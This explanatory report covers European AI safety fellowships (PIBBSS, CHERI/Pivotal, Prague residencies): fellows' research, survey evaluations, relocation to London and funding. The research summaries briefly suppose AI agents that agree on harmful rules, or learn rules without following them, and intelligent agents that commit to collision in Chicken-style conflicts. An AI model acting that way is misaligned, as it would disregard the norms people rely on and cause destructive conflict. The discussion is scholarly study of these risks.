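Oldenburg's project was about how an AI agent could learn the unwritten rules of a society it has just joined. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that assume everyone else follows the same rules, even though a newcomer doesn't know what they are. If someone repeatedly passes up an easy reward, the newcomer can take this as evidence of a rule against collecting it.

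Suppose an agent assigns a 10% probability to there being a rule against taking apples from a neighbour's land. It then sees someone leave a neighbour's apples alone, which it would expect 90% of the time if the rule existed and 20% otherwise. By Bayes' theorem, the probability rises to 33%. A second such observation raises it to 69%, and a third to 91%. These numbers are illustrative, but the agents in the paper updated their beliefs in this way.

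The researchers tested the agents in a simulated world adapted from Melting Pot, a set of environments made by Google DeepMind. Agents ate apples, which grew back more slowly if they picked an area bare or let the river get dirty. Some rules prohibited an action, such as taking apples from someone else's territory. Others required an action. For instance, a cleaner had to clean the river within 20 steps once it was more than 30% polluted, and a farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples.

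In the first experiment, one newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. It considered 68 possible rules and learned most of the real ones within 300 steps. Agents that learn norms by trial and error had needed millions of steps. The comparison favours the new method, since its agents started with a fairly accurate model of their world and a list of possible rules, which a newcomer to a human society doesn't have.

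The newcomer also believed in too many rules. After 300 steps it had learned 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. There were five real rules, so it had accepted about four of them and about nine that didn't exist. For example, it wrongly concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was very dirty, because the agents kept the river fairly clean and it never saw anyone move in those conditions. It was also slow to learn that farmers had to pay cleaners, apparently because farmers often struggled to catch up with the cleaner.

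Groups of agents that followed the rules collected more reward in total and kept more of the apple fields alive than groups without rules.

In another experiment, agents died and newcomers replaced them. The group kept its prohibitions even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but forgot its obligations even when they lived for 600. Every agent could demonstrate a prohibition, while only the two agents with the same role could demonstrate an obligation. Agents also changed which rules they were trying to follow every ten steps, so one might abandon a job halfway through, leaving newcomers with less evidence that the rule existed.

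Finally, the researchers put together three agents that had not learned any rules. The agents copied apparent patterns in each other's behaviour and eventually agreed on some rules, many of which served no purpose. Having AI systems learn local norms may therefore not make them safe, because agents that are good at agreeing on rules can agree on useless or harmful ones.

The researchers gave these agents a built-in motivation to follow rules and left out punishment. An agent that had learned the rules but had no motivation to follow them would be a different problem, probably a more worrying one for AI safety.

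Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan published the work at AAMAS 2024, a peer-reviewed academic conference on systems of interacting agents. The conference took place in May, about eight months after the fellowship, so academic publication, which had delayed much of the 2022 cohort's work, could be reasonably fast.

### Decisions that don't depend on what you learn

Soto worked with Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. In a thought experiment that illustrates the basic idea, someone tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid after heads.

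Once you've seen heads, paying gains you nothing. Before the toss, though, a commitment to pay is worth $450 on average, because you have an even chance of gaining $1,000 or losing $100. An updateless agent pays, because it follows the plan that looked best before it saw the coin.

Soto's project dealt with a version in which the uncertainty is mathematical. Suppose the result depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. The answer is fixed, but the agent doesn't know it and could find out by calculating. If the agent lets its choice depend on the answer, it may lose the advantage of having committed earlier, but if it never lets its choices depend on mathematics it learns later, it will make bad decisions in many other situations.

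Soto, Demski and Alex Appel looked for an algorithm that would handle this well. They set out the properties they wanted, then studied which were compatible. Their framework used logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities over time.

The resulting algorithm had many of the desired properties but lacked some important ones. PIBBSS listed the work among the summer's highlights and said it had led to significant results. Both assessments can be right, because learning that two desirable properties conflict can be valuable even if the original goal was an algorithm with both.

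Soto brought the main lesson to a wider audience in the post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Soto argued that being updateless wouldn't guarantee that very intelligent AI systems avoid destructive conflicts, although some people had hoped it would. The example was the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If one driver will swerve whenever the other goes straight, the other can exploit this by going straight. Each therefore has a reason to commit to going straight before learning what the other will do, and if both commit, they crash.

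Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, objected that updatelessness had never meant refusing to learn. In his view, an updateless agent can learn anything, because it responds to new information in the way its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed with that definition but said it did not solve the problem. The earlier self still has to decide which information can change the agent's actions, and agents with different starting beliefs may decide differently and end up in conflict.

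A LessWrong moderator promoted the post to the site's curated selection, though he thought some of its descriptions of updatelessness were slightly off. Another reader, commenting before any formal publication, called Soto's technical report for PIBBSS "amazing, very helpful". The complications it described put that reader off so much that they reconsidered the whole approach and were inclined to let agents use all the mathematics they learn.

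*Martín Soto CV*, which Soto wrote after joining the Center on Long-Term Risk in October 2023, still listed the work as a technical report with a paper "coming soon". Demski continued to study related questions. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport used several versions of updateless decision theory to examine when agents keep their properties over time. Soto isn't an author of that paper, so it shouldn't count as the one he promised.

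### Research from Switzerland and the Prague residencies

The written record is much richer for PIBBSS than for the Swiss fellows. One difficulty is that some accounts, such as Manon Gouiran's of her work in 2021, describe unfinished projects. She told GCRI that she and her collaborators there were preparing a paper on moral circle expansion and would present a poster at the annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis.

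Gouiran, a former CHERI fellow, did this work in a separate collaboration, so it isn't a product of CHERI. She didn't describe what her CHERI project produced. A paper in preparation may also never be published.

One case isn't enough to estimate what share of the Swiss projects concerned AI. CHERI also accepted work on other catastrophic risks, so even with a complete list of its fellows' papers, a reader would have to pick out those on AI before comparing them with PIBBSS's. The comparison would still be unequal, because many CHERI fellows were students and most PIBBSS fellows already had research experience.

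Papers are an even poorer measure of the Prague residencies, because residents in 2022 didn't have to produce anything and teams in 2023 could meet Epistea's requirements with software or a workshop. Epistea's attendance figures and suggested projects show who came and what it hoped they would attempt, but not what research they completed.

### How much credit a fellowship deserves

Even when a fellow clearly worked on a paper during the summer, the programme may not have made much difference to it. Many PIBBSS fellows were already researchers and would have written something that year anyway. The longer the gap between the fellowship and the paper, the more other people, jobs and grants may have contributed, so three months of fellowship work may be a small part of a paper that appears two years later.

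Weil spent about six months on his article, and the fellowship lasted three, so at least about half the work took place outside the programme. As a law professor, he already knew how to write a long legal article. The fellowship is more likely to have influenced his choice of subject, because AXRP introduced him as someone who mainly worked on climate change law. PIBBSS deserves much more credit for the article if he would otherwise have spent those months on climate law than if he had already decided to write about AI.

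In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, a post published in June 2024, Corlouer credits the 2023 fellowship, separate funding for the last quarter of that year and a PIBBSS affiliateship in 2024. The post came out about nine months after the fellowship ended, so PIBBSS as an organisation can reasonably be given much of the credit, but the summer programme less. Corlouer had also helped with the 2022 fellowship, so he was already in contact with PIBBSS before he became a fellow.

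Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan thanked PIBBSS for funding parts of their project, which implies that other parts had different support. Soto had been a scholar at MATS, another programme with mentors, shortly before the PIBBSS fellowship. His mentor continued to work on updateless decisions with other people, so research on the topic would probably have continued without Soto, but it might not have produced this algorithm.

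Shared credit also leads to double counting. If three funders each support a third of a paper and each lists it as an achievement, readers of their reports may count three papers. Funders could avoid this by stating what share of the time or money they provided, though that wouldn't show what the researcher would have done without them.

An independent expert could compare each fellow's first and last project reports to see which ideas, proofs or experiments were new. This would measure the progress made during the fellowship, whatever happened to the work afterwards. To estimate how much of that progress depended on the fellowship, the expert would also need to know what similar researchers achieved that summer without a place. Applicants who had only just missed a place would be the most useful comparison.

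More direct evidence of a programme's contribution comes from a 2023 fellow, who told PIBBSS that they did most of the writing for a paper of more than 70 pages in about six weeks at Fixed Point, and that the office was very good for their productivity. They might have written it at home anyway, but they could probably judge better than anyone else how much longer that would have taken.

Counting papers can make a programme look less useful than it was. One fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience can't simply be transferred to the study of AI models, and that some may not be useful there at all. A result like this can save other researchers months of work if they hear about it, but it's hard to publish.

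## What participants gained

After its first fellowship, PIBBSS judged that most of the value had come from fellows understanding AI risk better, and only part from their research output. Such gains are hard to credit to a programme, because people also learn and change careers without one.

### What would count as an effect

A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If a fellow takes a job in AI safety that she would have got at the same time anyway, the programme had no effect on her career. If she got the job a year sooner because of the programme, the effect is an extra year of work in AI safety.

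Thomas-Walters (2026) adds in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that if a participant's employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the programme has changed who does the work but not how much of it gets done.

Nobody can observe the same person with and without a fellowship, so an evaluator needs a comparison group, ideally one chosen by lottery. Sarah Cohodes, Helen Ho and Silvia Robles studied summer programmes in science and engineering at an American university by randomly assigning able high school students to six weeks on site, one week on site, six months of occasional online meetings, or no programme. According to NBER's *STEM Summer Programs and Students’ Educational Outcomes* (2022), 50.7% of the six-week group had a science or engineering degree within four years of starting college, compared with 34% of the students who got no programme, so the effect was about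 17 percentage points.

Evaluators who can't assign places by lottery have used other comparison groups. *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention* compared alumni of an American fellowship with applicants who were interviewed but didn't get a place. Those applicants were probably slightly weaker candidates, which would make the fellowship look better than it was. *Bruins-in-Genomics*, an evaluation of a summer programme in computational biology, compared participants with 72 students who had turned down a place. The two groups had similar grades, but the students who declined may have been less interested in research or had a better alternative.

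A third approach is to compare participants with similar people who never joined. *Broadening participation* matched American science students on 11 characteristics, including grades and the intention to become a scientist, then followed them for more than 20 years. The study used matching because students who win competitive places are probably already on their way to success.

Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, looked for comparisons like these at 17 AI safety programmes, including PIBBSS but not the Swiss fellowship. None had published one, although all of them rejected most applicants and kept the applicants' scores and contact details.

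### The joint survey of 2022

The joint survey of fellows at CHERI, Stanford and Cambridge had no comparison group either, but its author described the method and its faults in unusual detail. The idea came from a conversation with Naomi Nederlof, CHERI's founder. Organisers from the three programmes agreed on the questions and set aside time for fellows to fill in questionnaires at the start, middle and end of the summer. The author had helped design Cambridge's application process but didn't run the fellowship day to day.

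The organisers thought fellows would be more candid if nobody could identify them. There were so few fellows that programme, subject and gender were often enough to identify someone. The organisers therefore asked each fellow to make up a code, from personal details or a random number, and enter it in every questionnaire. Fellows gave their programme, subject and gender only in the last questionnaire, so their earlier answers could count towards a programme's results only if they completed that one and entered the same code.

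Many fellows skipped a questionnaire or failed to reproduce their code. Twice, two fellows came up with the same code, so the author had to discard four sets of answers. The table compares the numbers of fellows who remained with the 78 people who took part in the three programmes.

| Fellows who | Number | Share of all fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in at least one questionnaire | 68 | 87% |
| Filled in the last one | 50 | 64% |
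| Could be linked from the last to the middle one | 29 | 37% |
| Could be linked from the last to the first one | 25 | 32% |
| Completed all three | 20 | 26% |

The survey's evidence on how individual fellows changed over the summer therefore comes from about a third of them. Fellows who had lost interest were probably less likely to fill in the last form, so the results may be too favourable.

### Careers

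At the start, fellows described what they would have done if they had not got a place. The most common answers were an internship unrelated to existential risk, research or study on their own, nothing related to their career, and an effective altruism job outside existential risk. So the programmes changed what many fellows did that summer. The effect on their careers is less clear, because someone who would have spent July at an ordinary company might still have applied for AI safety jobs that autumn.

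The organisers also asked for the probability that fellows would spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average was about 0.8 at the start and didn't measurably rise. The survey's author concluded that the programmes, with the possible exception of CHERI, generally didn't change fellows' commitment much.

One possible reason is that there was little room for an increase. A fellow who starts at 0.8 can go up by at most 0.2, and a careful person won't claim to be certain about a career.

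An unchanged average can also hide an effect if participants would otherwise have become less committed. In *Examining Undergraduates’ Intentions to Pursue a Science Career*, a study of an American biomedical training programme, students' intentions to do research weakened during college, whether or not they took part in the programme. Against such a decline, a programme that kept its students' intentions steady would have had an effect. But those students had several years to change their minds, while the fellowships lasted eight or ten weeks, so a similar decline probably explains little of the fellowships' result.

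The question also measured fellows' intentions, so a fellow who answered 0.8 both times could still have left with a better chance of being hired. Respondents said the most valuable parts of the summer were meeting people, learning to do research and becoming a stronger candidate for academic jobs. Few chose becoming a stronger candidate for industry jobs.

Fellows changed some of their views. They ranked the greatest existential risks at the start and end of the program. AI was clearly the most common first choice both times, while climate change fell in the rankings. Fellows had spent the summer among people who worry about AI, so the shift may reflect good arguments, social pressure or both.

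### Research skills

Fellows rated how comfortable they would be with a research project of at least a year, such as a PhD. The average stayed level because many fellows became slightly more comfortable while a few became much less so. The author suspected that those few had had a "rude awakening" about what research is like.

At the end, fellows also rated how much the programme had improved their research skills, on a scale where 5 meant as much as an academic internship of the same length. The average was 5.7, but many fellows may never have done such an internship and could only guess what they would have learned.

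Fellows listed learning to do research among the main benefits but felt no more comfortable doing it, which puzzled one reader. The author suggested that people can get better at research while discovering how hard it is. For example, a student who has only written essays may feel ready for a PhD, then spend three weeks on a question that turns out to have no clear answer. She learns something useful about choosing questions but becomes less confident.

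The author's other explanation was that fellows may not have improved much but wanted to believe they had. At all three programmes, fellows' comfort with running a large project, such as starting an organisation, rose more than their comfort with research, even though nobody was teaching them to run projects. The fellows were mostly young and may have been growing more confident in general. The author and the reader agreed that asking the mentors would be a better test.

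### Time in the same place

CHERI's experiment with a partly in-person summer worked on the survey's measures of friendship and contacts. Partly and fully in-person fellows reported about the same sense of belonging to a group, while fully remote fellows reported much less. Remote fellows finished the summer with about four people they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, such as an introduction, compared with about ten for the others. Remote fellows expected to stay in touch with two fellows, and the others with about five.

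Fellows at all three programmes generally rated their enjoyment around 8 or 9 out of 10, but those who attended fully in person gave ratings about a point higher than the rest. According to the survey report, this might explain why Cambridge, where nearly everyone was fully in person, had the highest ratings.

Cohodes and Ho's trial provides stronger evidence on the same question, though it studied younger students and measured a different outcome. One week on site raised the share with a science or engineering degree after four years from 34% to 46.8%, about three-quarters of the effect of six weeks. The online programme raised it to only 37.2%. *Residential versus Online* (Cohodes, Ho and colleagues, 2024) followed the students for longer and found that all the programmes increased graduation within six years, but only the in-person ones increased the number of science and engineering degrees.

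This makes CHERI's result more believable, but it doesn't show organisers how many weeks researchers need together, since a fellow may make friends in one week but need six to write a paper with them.

### Why the three programmes weren't a natural experiment

The survey expressed the hope that three similar programmes with different designs would provide a natural experiment, in which events outside people's control sort them into groups almost as a lottery would. For example, if a burst pipe had forced CHERI to send half its fellows home at random, a researcher could have compared them with those who stayed.

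In 2022, applicants decided where to apply, and each programme chose among them in its own way. Students who already had friends in the field may have been more likely to hear about the Cambridge programme, and would have left with more contacts wherever they spent the summer.

The programmes also differed in ways other than format. Most of the fully in-person fellows were at Cambridge, which ran for ten weeks and provided college accommodation and free meals. Most of the partly in-person fellows were at CHERI, which ran for eight weeks and had a different way of finding mentors. If the Cambridge fellows enjoyed themselves more, the reason could have been the office, the college, the two extra weeks or the other fellows.

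Stanford had remote and in-person fellows in the same programme, which allows a fairer comparison. But it couldn't help with visas, so its remote group probably included more people who lived far from other researchers and started with fewer contacts.

A commenter on Thomas-Walters's post suggested a proper test, in which organisers would randomly assign applicants to one programme or another. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of fellows who enter the field, an evaluator would need about 90 people in each group. At 21 fellows a year, CHERI would have taken almost nine summers to admit the roughly 180 people required. In a single cohort with ten fellows in each group, the same difference would amount to two people, which could easily be chance.

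### Why the Swiss fellows looked different

CHERI's fellows were less committed to a career in existential risk than the other fellows surveyed, by about one standard deviation. Their answers also changed more over the summer. Four considerably lowered their probability of pursuing such a career, while the largest increase in the survey also came from a CHERI fellow.

The number of people is very small. If a third of the 25 fellows whose first and last answers could be linked came from CHERI, its group would be about eight people, and four fellows would be about half of it.

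The survey offers three possible explanations for the lower commitment. CHERI had far fewer applicants, and a programme may need a large pool to find committed people. CHERI might also have been in touch with less committed parts of the effective altruism community. Finally, the other programmes might have given more weight to commitment when choosing fellows.

Nederlof replied in the comments that the first explanation was possible but that CHERI's deliberate choice of some newcomers also mattered. She also corrected the account of CHERI's advertising, saying that CHERI hadn't used Facebook advertisements and that most of the newcomers had come through Swiss university newsletters, which the author had left out.

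One would expect larger swings from such a group. Someone who has thought about existential risk for three years is unlikely to change their mind over eight weeks of research, whereas someone who first read about it that spring has much more to learn. They may find a career, or find that they dislike the work. A funder who wants more researchers will count the second outcome as a loss, but it can save the student from starting the wrong PhD.

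### How newcomers can make a good programme look bad

Two hypothetical programmes each have 20 fellows. One admits committed students and raises each student's chance of entering the field from 80% to 85%. The other admits newcomers and raises each newcomer's chance from 5% to 25%.

On average, the programme for newcomers adds four people to the field, while the programme for committed students adds one. More fellows from the programme for committed students enter the field (17, compared with five), but 16 of them would have done so anyway. An evaluator who looks only at careers will wrongly think that this programme is more than three times as good as the one for newcomers.

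Surveying fellows at the start and end doesn't solve the problem. Suppose new fellows, excited about getting a place, put their chance at 40% on the first day. By the last day, a quarter of them say 90% and the rest say 5%. The average has fallen from 40% to about 26%, even though the programme has raised their real chance from 5% to 25%. The first day is a poor baseline because the newsletter, the application and the offer of a paid place have already had an effect by then.

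Some evidence suggests that newcomers respond strongly. The organiser of a fellowship at the University of Chicago that summer, where about two-thirds of fellows were new to the subject, reported a dramatic rise in how important these newcomers thought work on existential risk was. Many also said they intended to work on it, which they hadn't said before. They may not have acted on these intentions, and they were giving their answers to the people who had just paid them, but the contrast with the joint survey, where the average stayed level, is striking.

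Nederlof had assumed that committed students rejected by CHERI would probably get into a similar programme. The joint survey gives some reason to doubt this, since similar fellowships weren't among the most common alternatives that fellows listed. Cambridge had 27 applicants for each place, so many committed students must have ended up with nothing similar. CHERI could have had a real effect on some committed students too.

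The argument for newcomers also assumes that every career is equally valuable. A commenter who had selected participants for ML4Good's bootcamps expected the best three people in a group of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and thought the programme was mostly for those three. Thomas-Walters argued, in reply to a similar point from another reader, that such people are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Both could be right. If a fellowship brings a brilliant researcher into the field a year earlier than she would have entered anyway, that year might be worth more than several ordinary careers. An organiser would need to know how much time the fellowship saves her, but the joint survey had no question about this.

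### How PIBBSS estimated its effect

After the 2022 fellowship, the PIBBSS organisers estimated that 11 to 15 of the 20 fellows had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. They also believed the programme made a significant counterfactual difference to 12 of them.

They based the figure of 12 mainly on what fellows had known beforehand, since many had come with little or no exposure to the subject. They added that some fellows had since changed their research or career, taken jobs or begun helping others enter the field. One was organising a workshop on AI risk at a conference on artificial life, and three were writing an introduction to the subject for physicists and biologists.

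Fellows' prior exposure to AI risk is good evidence about how much they learned. A biologist who had never studied AI risk and then spends a summer on it almost certainly knows more than she otherwise would. Prior exposure is weaker evidence about whether the fellowship changed careers, because anyone who applies for a fellowship in AI alignment must already have some interest in it. ChatGPT also came out a few months after the fellowship ended and drew many academics to AI, so some of the 12 might have come to the field anyway. The organisers said it was largely too early to tell whether fellows would stay. They also didn't define what counted as a significant effect, so it's unclear whether the 12 changed careers or only some of their opinions.

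BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* shows how much the definition matters. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, found that 123 graduates of its 2022 course were working roughly full-time in the field, up from 18 at the start. It estimated that only 20 of them wouldn't have been doing so without the course, and that it had helped another 85 find opportunities or do better work. It based the estimate on a 2024 survey and the career plans participants had described in 2022. The plans are especially useful because participants wrote them before they knew how things would turn out. If PIBBSS had counted only fellows who moved into full-time work and wouldn't have done so otherwise, its figure might have been well below 12.

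PIBBSS reported that its 2023 fellowship led to more moves into AI risk research that would not otherwise have happened than the previous year's, and said it was pleasantly surprised by the fellows' lasting commitment. Fellows had gone on to teach university courses on AI safety, join other programmes or organisations, or become PIBBSS affiliates. The organisers gave no number this time, and they were writing only a few months after the fellowship. They also chose the affiliates themselves, so that outcome partly reflects their own decisions.

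In comments that PIBBSS chose to publish, one fellow said that working on a language model project, seeing what full-time alignment research was like and having a community had made them more confident about working in the field. Another said they could now approach about 30 new people with research questions. In-person fellows in the joint survey were asked a different question, and on average felt able to ask about 10 people for a career favour.

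In a later appeal for funding, PIBBSS named the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI among its alumni's employers. By then it had supported about 50 researchers through its fellowships, but it didn't say how many worked at each organisation. The list shows that some alumni found jobs in AI safety. ERA, the Cambridge programme, published a similar account of its alumni's careers and warned that it wasn't meant as proof of impact.

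PIBBSS could still learn more about its early cohorts through a method Thomas-Walters proposes, which compares people who narrowly got a place with those who narrowly missed one and checks who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Much of this information is on public profiles, so rejected applicants wouldn't have to fill in a survey. She says programmes should still ask for their consent, or establish another legal basis, before using their old scores. A cohort of 20 is too small to give a clear answer, so several programmes would have to combine their records. The result would apply mainly to borderline applicants and might miss a large effect on the strongest fellows.

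## Why programmes ended, moved or changed subject

By the summer of 2024 the Swiss fellowship had been renamed, PIBBSS had left Prague, and both were running in London. Epistea had already narrowed the subject of its autumn residency. Closing, moving, changing name and changing subject are different outcomes that can have opposite causes, so these changes don't by themselves show that AI safety programmes can't survive in continental Europe. Lack of money may explain why a programme closes, but probably not why one moves to an expensive city and adds a second cohort.

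### What happened to each programme

The Swiss fellowship continued in London under a new name, and its subject gradually changed. Pivotal counted its first London summer, from 1 July to 30 August 2024, as its fourth fellowship, continuing the numbering from Switzerland. Pivotal Research (2024) then announced a winter cohort for February to April 2025, and it has since planned two cohorts a year. A Harvard FAS Career Services notice for students, *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow* (2025), lists the cohort of February to April 2026 as the seventh. Pivotal scheduled the next one for 29 June to 28 August 2026.

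The subject changed more slowly than the location. CHERI had accepted work on global catastrophic risks in general. In 2024 the fellowship focused on technical AI safety, AI governance, and biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. In 2025 Häberli and Tilman listed three AI subjects and "AI-Bio", the overlap between AI and biological risks. Pivotal announced a separate nine-week fellowship on biodefense for August 2026 and described the main programme as an attempt to get more talented people working on AI.

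PIBBSS also moved to London, where it met again in the summer of 2026, but it kept its subject.

The Prague Fall Season stayed in the same place but changed its subject in 2023. It's unclear whether a third season took place, or whether Fixed Point, the house where Epistea held the first two, is still open. Epistea offered desks there for 2023. Refine, Conjecture's 2022 programme, is the closest to a clear closure, as no second cohort was expected a few weeks after it finished.

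### Why the Swiss fellowship left Switzerland

Staff at Pivotal Research said they moved the fellowship from Switzerland to London mainly because Switzerland had a comparatively small network of people working on global catastrophic risks. They wanted fellows to spend the summer among many other researchers. London had more of them, especially at the offices of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which also housed BlueDot Impact, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and part of the MATS programme.

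The staff also thought running more summers in Switzerland wouldn't create such a network. Fellowships are seasonal, and organisers can do little to keep people in the city afterwards. The Geneva fellowship lasted eight weeks, so its office needed another use for the rest of the year, and a fellow who wanted to stay in the field after August needed an employer.

Ozzie Gooen remarked in 2021 that researchers tended to leave Geneva for organisations elsewhere, which makes this explanation more believable. Pivotal's staff had reasons to favour London that Gooen did not, since they were recruiting for London and explaining a decision they had already made.

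The reader had also given an argument for staying. In London, Pivotal would be less distinct from ERA and MATS, and the move would take it out of mainland Europe, where fellowships were scarcer. The staff largely agreed, saying they saw significant value in having programmes in different places and were considering future projects outside the established centres.

The funder Oliver Habryka had made a related point about the AI Safety Camp in a passage that the Long-Term Future Fund reprinted in 2021. He wrote that people in Europe seemed to have too few opportunities to work on AI alignment, so he was particularly interested in paying for events there. But he also thought this made a grant to the camp riskier. If the camp became the main meeting place for alignment research in Europe and its quality was poor, it could cause long-term problems for the field.

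The move probably harmed the continent less than a closure would have, because Pivotal helped with travel and accommodation, so a student from Zurich could still take part. The students most likely to miss out were the kind of newcomers CHERI had found through Swiss university newsletters, since a student who has never heard of the field is less likely to come across a fellowship in another country. Pivotal still said it was particularly excited about applicants with little experience.

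At the same time, CHERI's founder, Naomi Nederlof, became an adviser, and Tobias Häberli and Tilman Räuker became co-directors. Häberli had been CHERI's programme director, and Räuker had managed technical AI safety research at ERA in Cambridge. Räuker's experience of running a fellowship in Britain may have made the move to London easier, though the staff didn't give it as a reason. They stressed that only the fellowship had moved, not the whole organisation. They also changed the name, because their work was no longer confined to Switzerland.

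In London, Pivotal's programme became less seasonal. It added a winter cohort and began to offer strong projects up to six months of further funding, mentorship and office space. In one recent cohort, 70% of the fellows who applied for an extension received money for it, according to the Harvard notice, which doesn't give the number of applicants.

Pivotal could have tried the same two measures in Geneva to keep people there for longer. But fellows on an extension would still have had few people in their field nearby, and most would have had to leave when the money ran out. The notice lists employers of former fellows, including GovAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, which all have their main offices in Britain. Fellows who work in London for the summer can meet people from these organisations without planning a trip.

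It's less clear why PIBBSS moved. The same network may have attracted it, but its fellows had benefited mainly from each other, and a group of 18 can talk in any city. Prague also had an alignment research group and an annual summer school, both supported by Epistea, so PIBBSS had more reason to stay there than CHERI had to stay in Geneva.

### Who paid

Funders have published the amounts of most known grants for these fellowships. The money came from the Long-Term Future Fund before 2023, and after that Open Philanthropy appears as the main funder of both. The later grant dates come from Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

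| Date | Funder | Programme | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | CHERI 2021, up to ten students | $34,064 |
| By July 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | CHERI 2021, four more students | $11,094 |
| Late 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | PIBBSS 2022 | $305,000 |
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy | PIBBSS 2023 | $239,000 |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | CHERI 2023, two grants | $286,500 |
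| March 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Pivotal's first London summer | $395,608 |
| November 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Pivotal's later fellowships | $866,446 |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | PIBBSS, three grants | $1,686,290 |

Funding for the Swiss fellowship grew after it moved from Geneva to London. Open Philanthropy had recommended $286,500 for the Geneva summer. The London grant was 38% larger, according to Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)* (2024). It was in Swiss francs, which fits the staff's statement that the organisation itself hadn't moved.

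The next grant, made in pounds, was £663,000 according to Open Philanthropy's *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships*. Good Ventures' *Pivotal Research — Research Fellowships* (2024) gives a later figure of £686,000, after an update in May 2025. By then Pivotal was running two cohorts a year, so the larger sum doesn't mean that each fellow cost more.

PIBBSS grew even faster. Open Philanthropy recommended $239,000 for its 2023 fellowship, and Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records grants worth about seven times as much.

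PIBBSS may also have had a second large donor in 2025. Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant data, has an entry titled *Grant to Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS)*, which lists about $1 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Jaan Tallinn as the source. Only $20,000 of this is a simple grant. The remaining $994,000 includes a pledge to match donations, so part of it may have depended on what other people gave. The exact sum may be unreliable, because the website marks the entry as needing attention. The entry gives the charity's name as Principles of Intelligence, so PIBBSS seems to have shortened its name by then.

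The table is incomplete. It lists no grants for PIBBSS in 2024 or for CHERI's 2022 fellowship, although stipends for CHERI's 21 fellows that year alone came to about CHF 126,000, nearly three times its two 2021 grants combined. Both programmes must have had income in those years that the table omits, so adding up the grants would underestimate what the programmes cost.

### What the funders doubted

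The Long-Term Future Fund was the only one of these funders to explain its decisions in detail. Gooen had doubts about the Swiss programme, which was untested and had few local candidates, but the sum involved was only about 2% of what the fund gave away in that round. He also thought the result "could be terrific" if organisers could copy the programme in other cities with strong effective altruism groups. The Swiss organisation itself moved its one fellowship to London instead of adding a second city.

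The $305,000 for PIBBSS was a much bigger bet, at about a seventh of the fund's total for that round. The fund made it largely because the mentors were strong, despite the worry that fellows might not stay in AI safety. Bergal and colleagues also wanted to learn how many would stay, which is a sensible reason to fund an experiment only if somebody later counts them.

PIBBSS reported after 2023 that it was pleasantly surprised by fellows' lasting commitment. Open Philanthropy's larger grants in 2025 suggest that it also thought the programme was working, but they don't show how many fellows stayed. Open Philanthropy's public notices are only a few sentences long and don't give its reasons for the grants, and it may have been expanding its support for AI safety training in general.

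According to its notices, Open Philanthropy made the grants under a programme to increase the number of people who work on global catastrophic risks and help them do so. A funder with that aim cares about where fellows work afterwards, and may well prefer a city with many possible employers. But nothing in the notices or in Pivotal's explanation suggests that Open Philanthropy encouraged the Swiss fellowship to move.

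### What a fellow cost

The PIBBSS grant came to $15,250 for each of the 20 fellows in 2022. Fellows received $3,000 a month, or at most $9,000 each over three months. That left at least $6,250 per fellow for two retreats, travel, accommodation and the organisers' work.

The real cost could have been higher, because PIBBSS had partner organisations that may have provided money, rooms or staff time not included in the grant. Some fellows may have kept a university salary for part of the summer, and any unpaid mentoring reduced the funder's spending but still used the field's resources. The cost could also have been lower if PIBBSS saved some of the grant for the following year.

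Dividing a grant by the number of fellows can be misleading. In 2023, Open Philanthropy's grant came to about $13,300 for each of the 18 fellows, almost $2,000 less than the year before. But PIBBSS had also begun giving all fellows accommodation and a desk in Prague for six weeks, which should have made the programme more expensive. It may have had other income, found savings elsewhere or had money left over from 2022.

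CHERI's first summer seems to have been much cheaper. If all 14 funded places were filled, the two grants come to about $3,200 a student. But that programme lasted six weeks instead of 12 and took students instead of graduate researchers. Gooen also wrote that the main grant would help provide the stipends, so it may not have covered all of them.

By 2023 the gap had probably closed. CHERI hasn't published how many fellows it had that year, but the Open Philanthropy grants would come to about $14,300 per fellow if there were 20, or about $11,500 if there were 25. Most of the increase since 2021 would have paid for additions by the organisers, such as a higher stipend and free accommodation for the whole summer.

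The stipend changed little with the move to London. Pivotal offered £5,000 for nine weeks in 2024, or about $700 a week, compared with just under $690 in Geneva. It also paid for lunch and dinner on weekdays.

### Paying for a house in Prague

Epistea had a different financial problem. A fellowship's largest costs, stipends and accommodation, stop when the fellows leave, but Epistea had to pay for a five-storey house all year even though its season lasted only about three and a half months.

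In May 2023 Epistea had no funding for the organisation as a whole. It relied on project grants and on fees for managing other organisations' money. It called this arrangement "not ideal" and was looking for a long-term funder. It was also still raising money for that year's residency.

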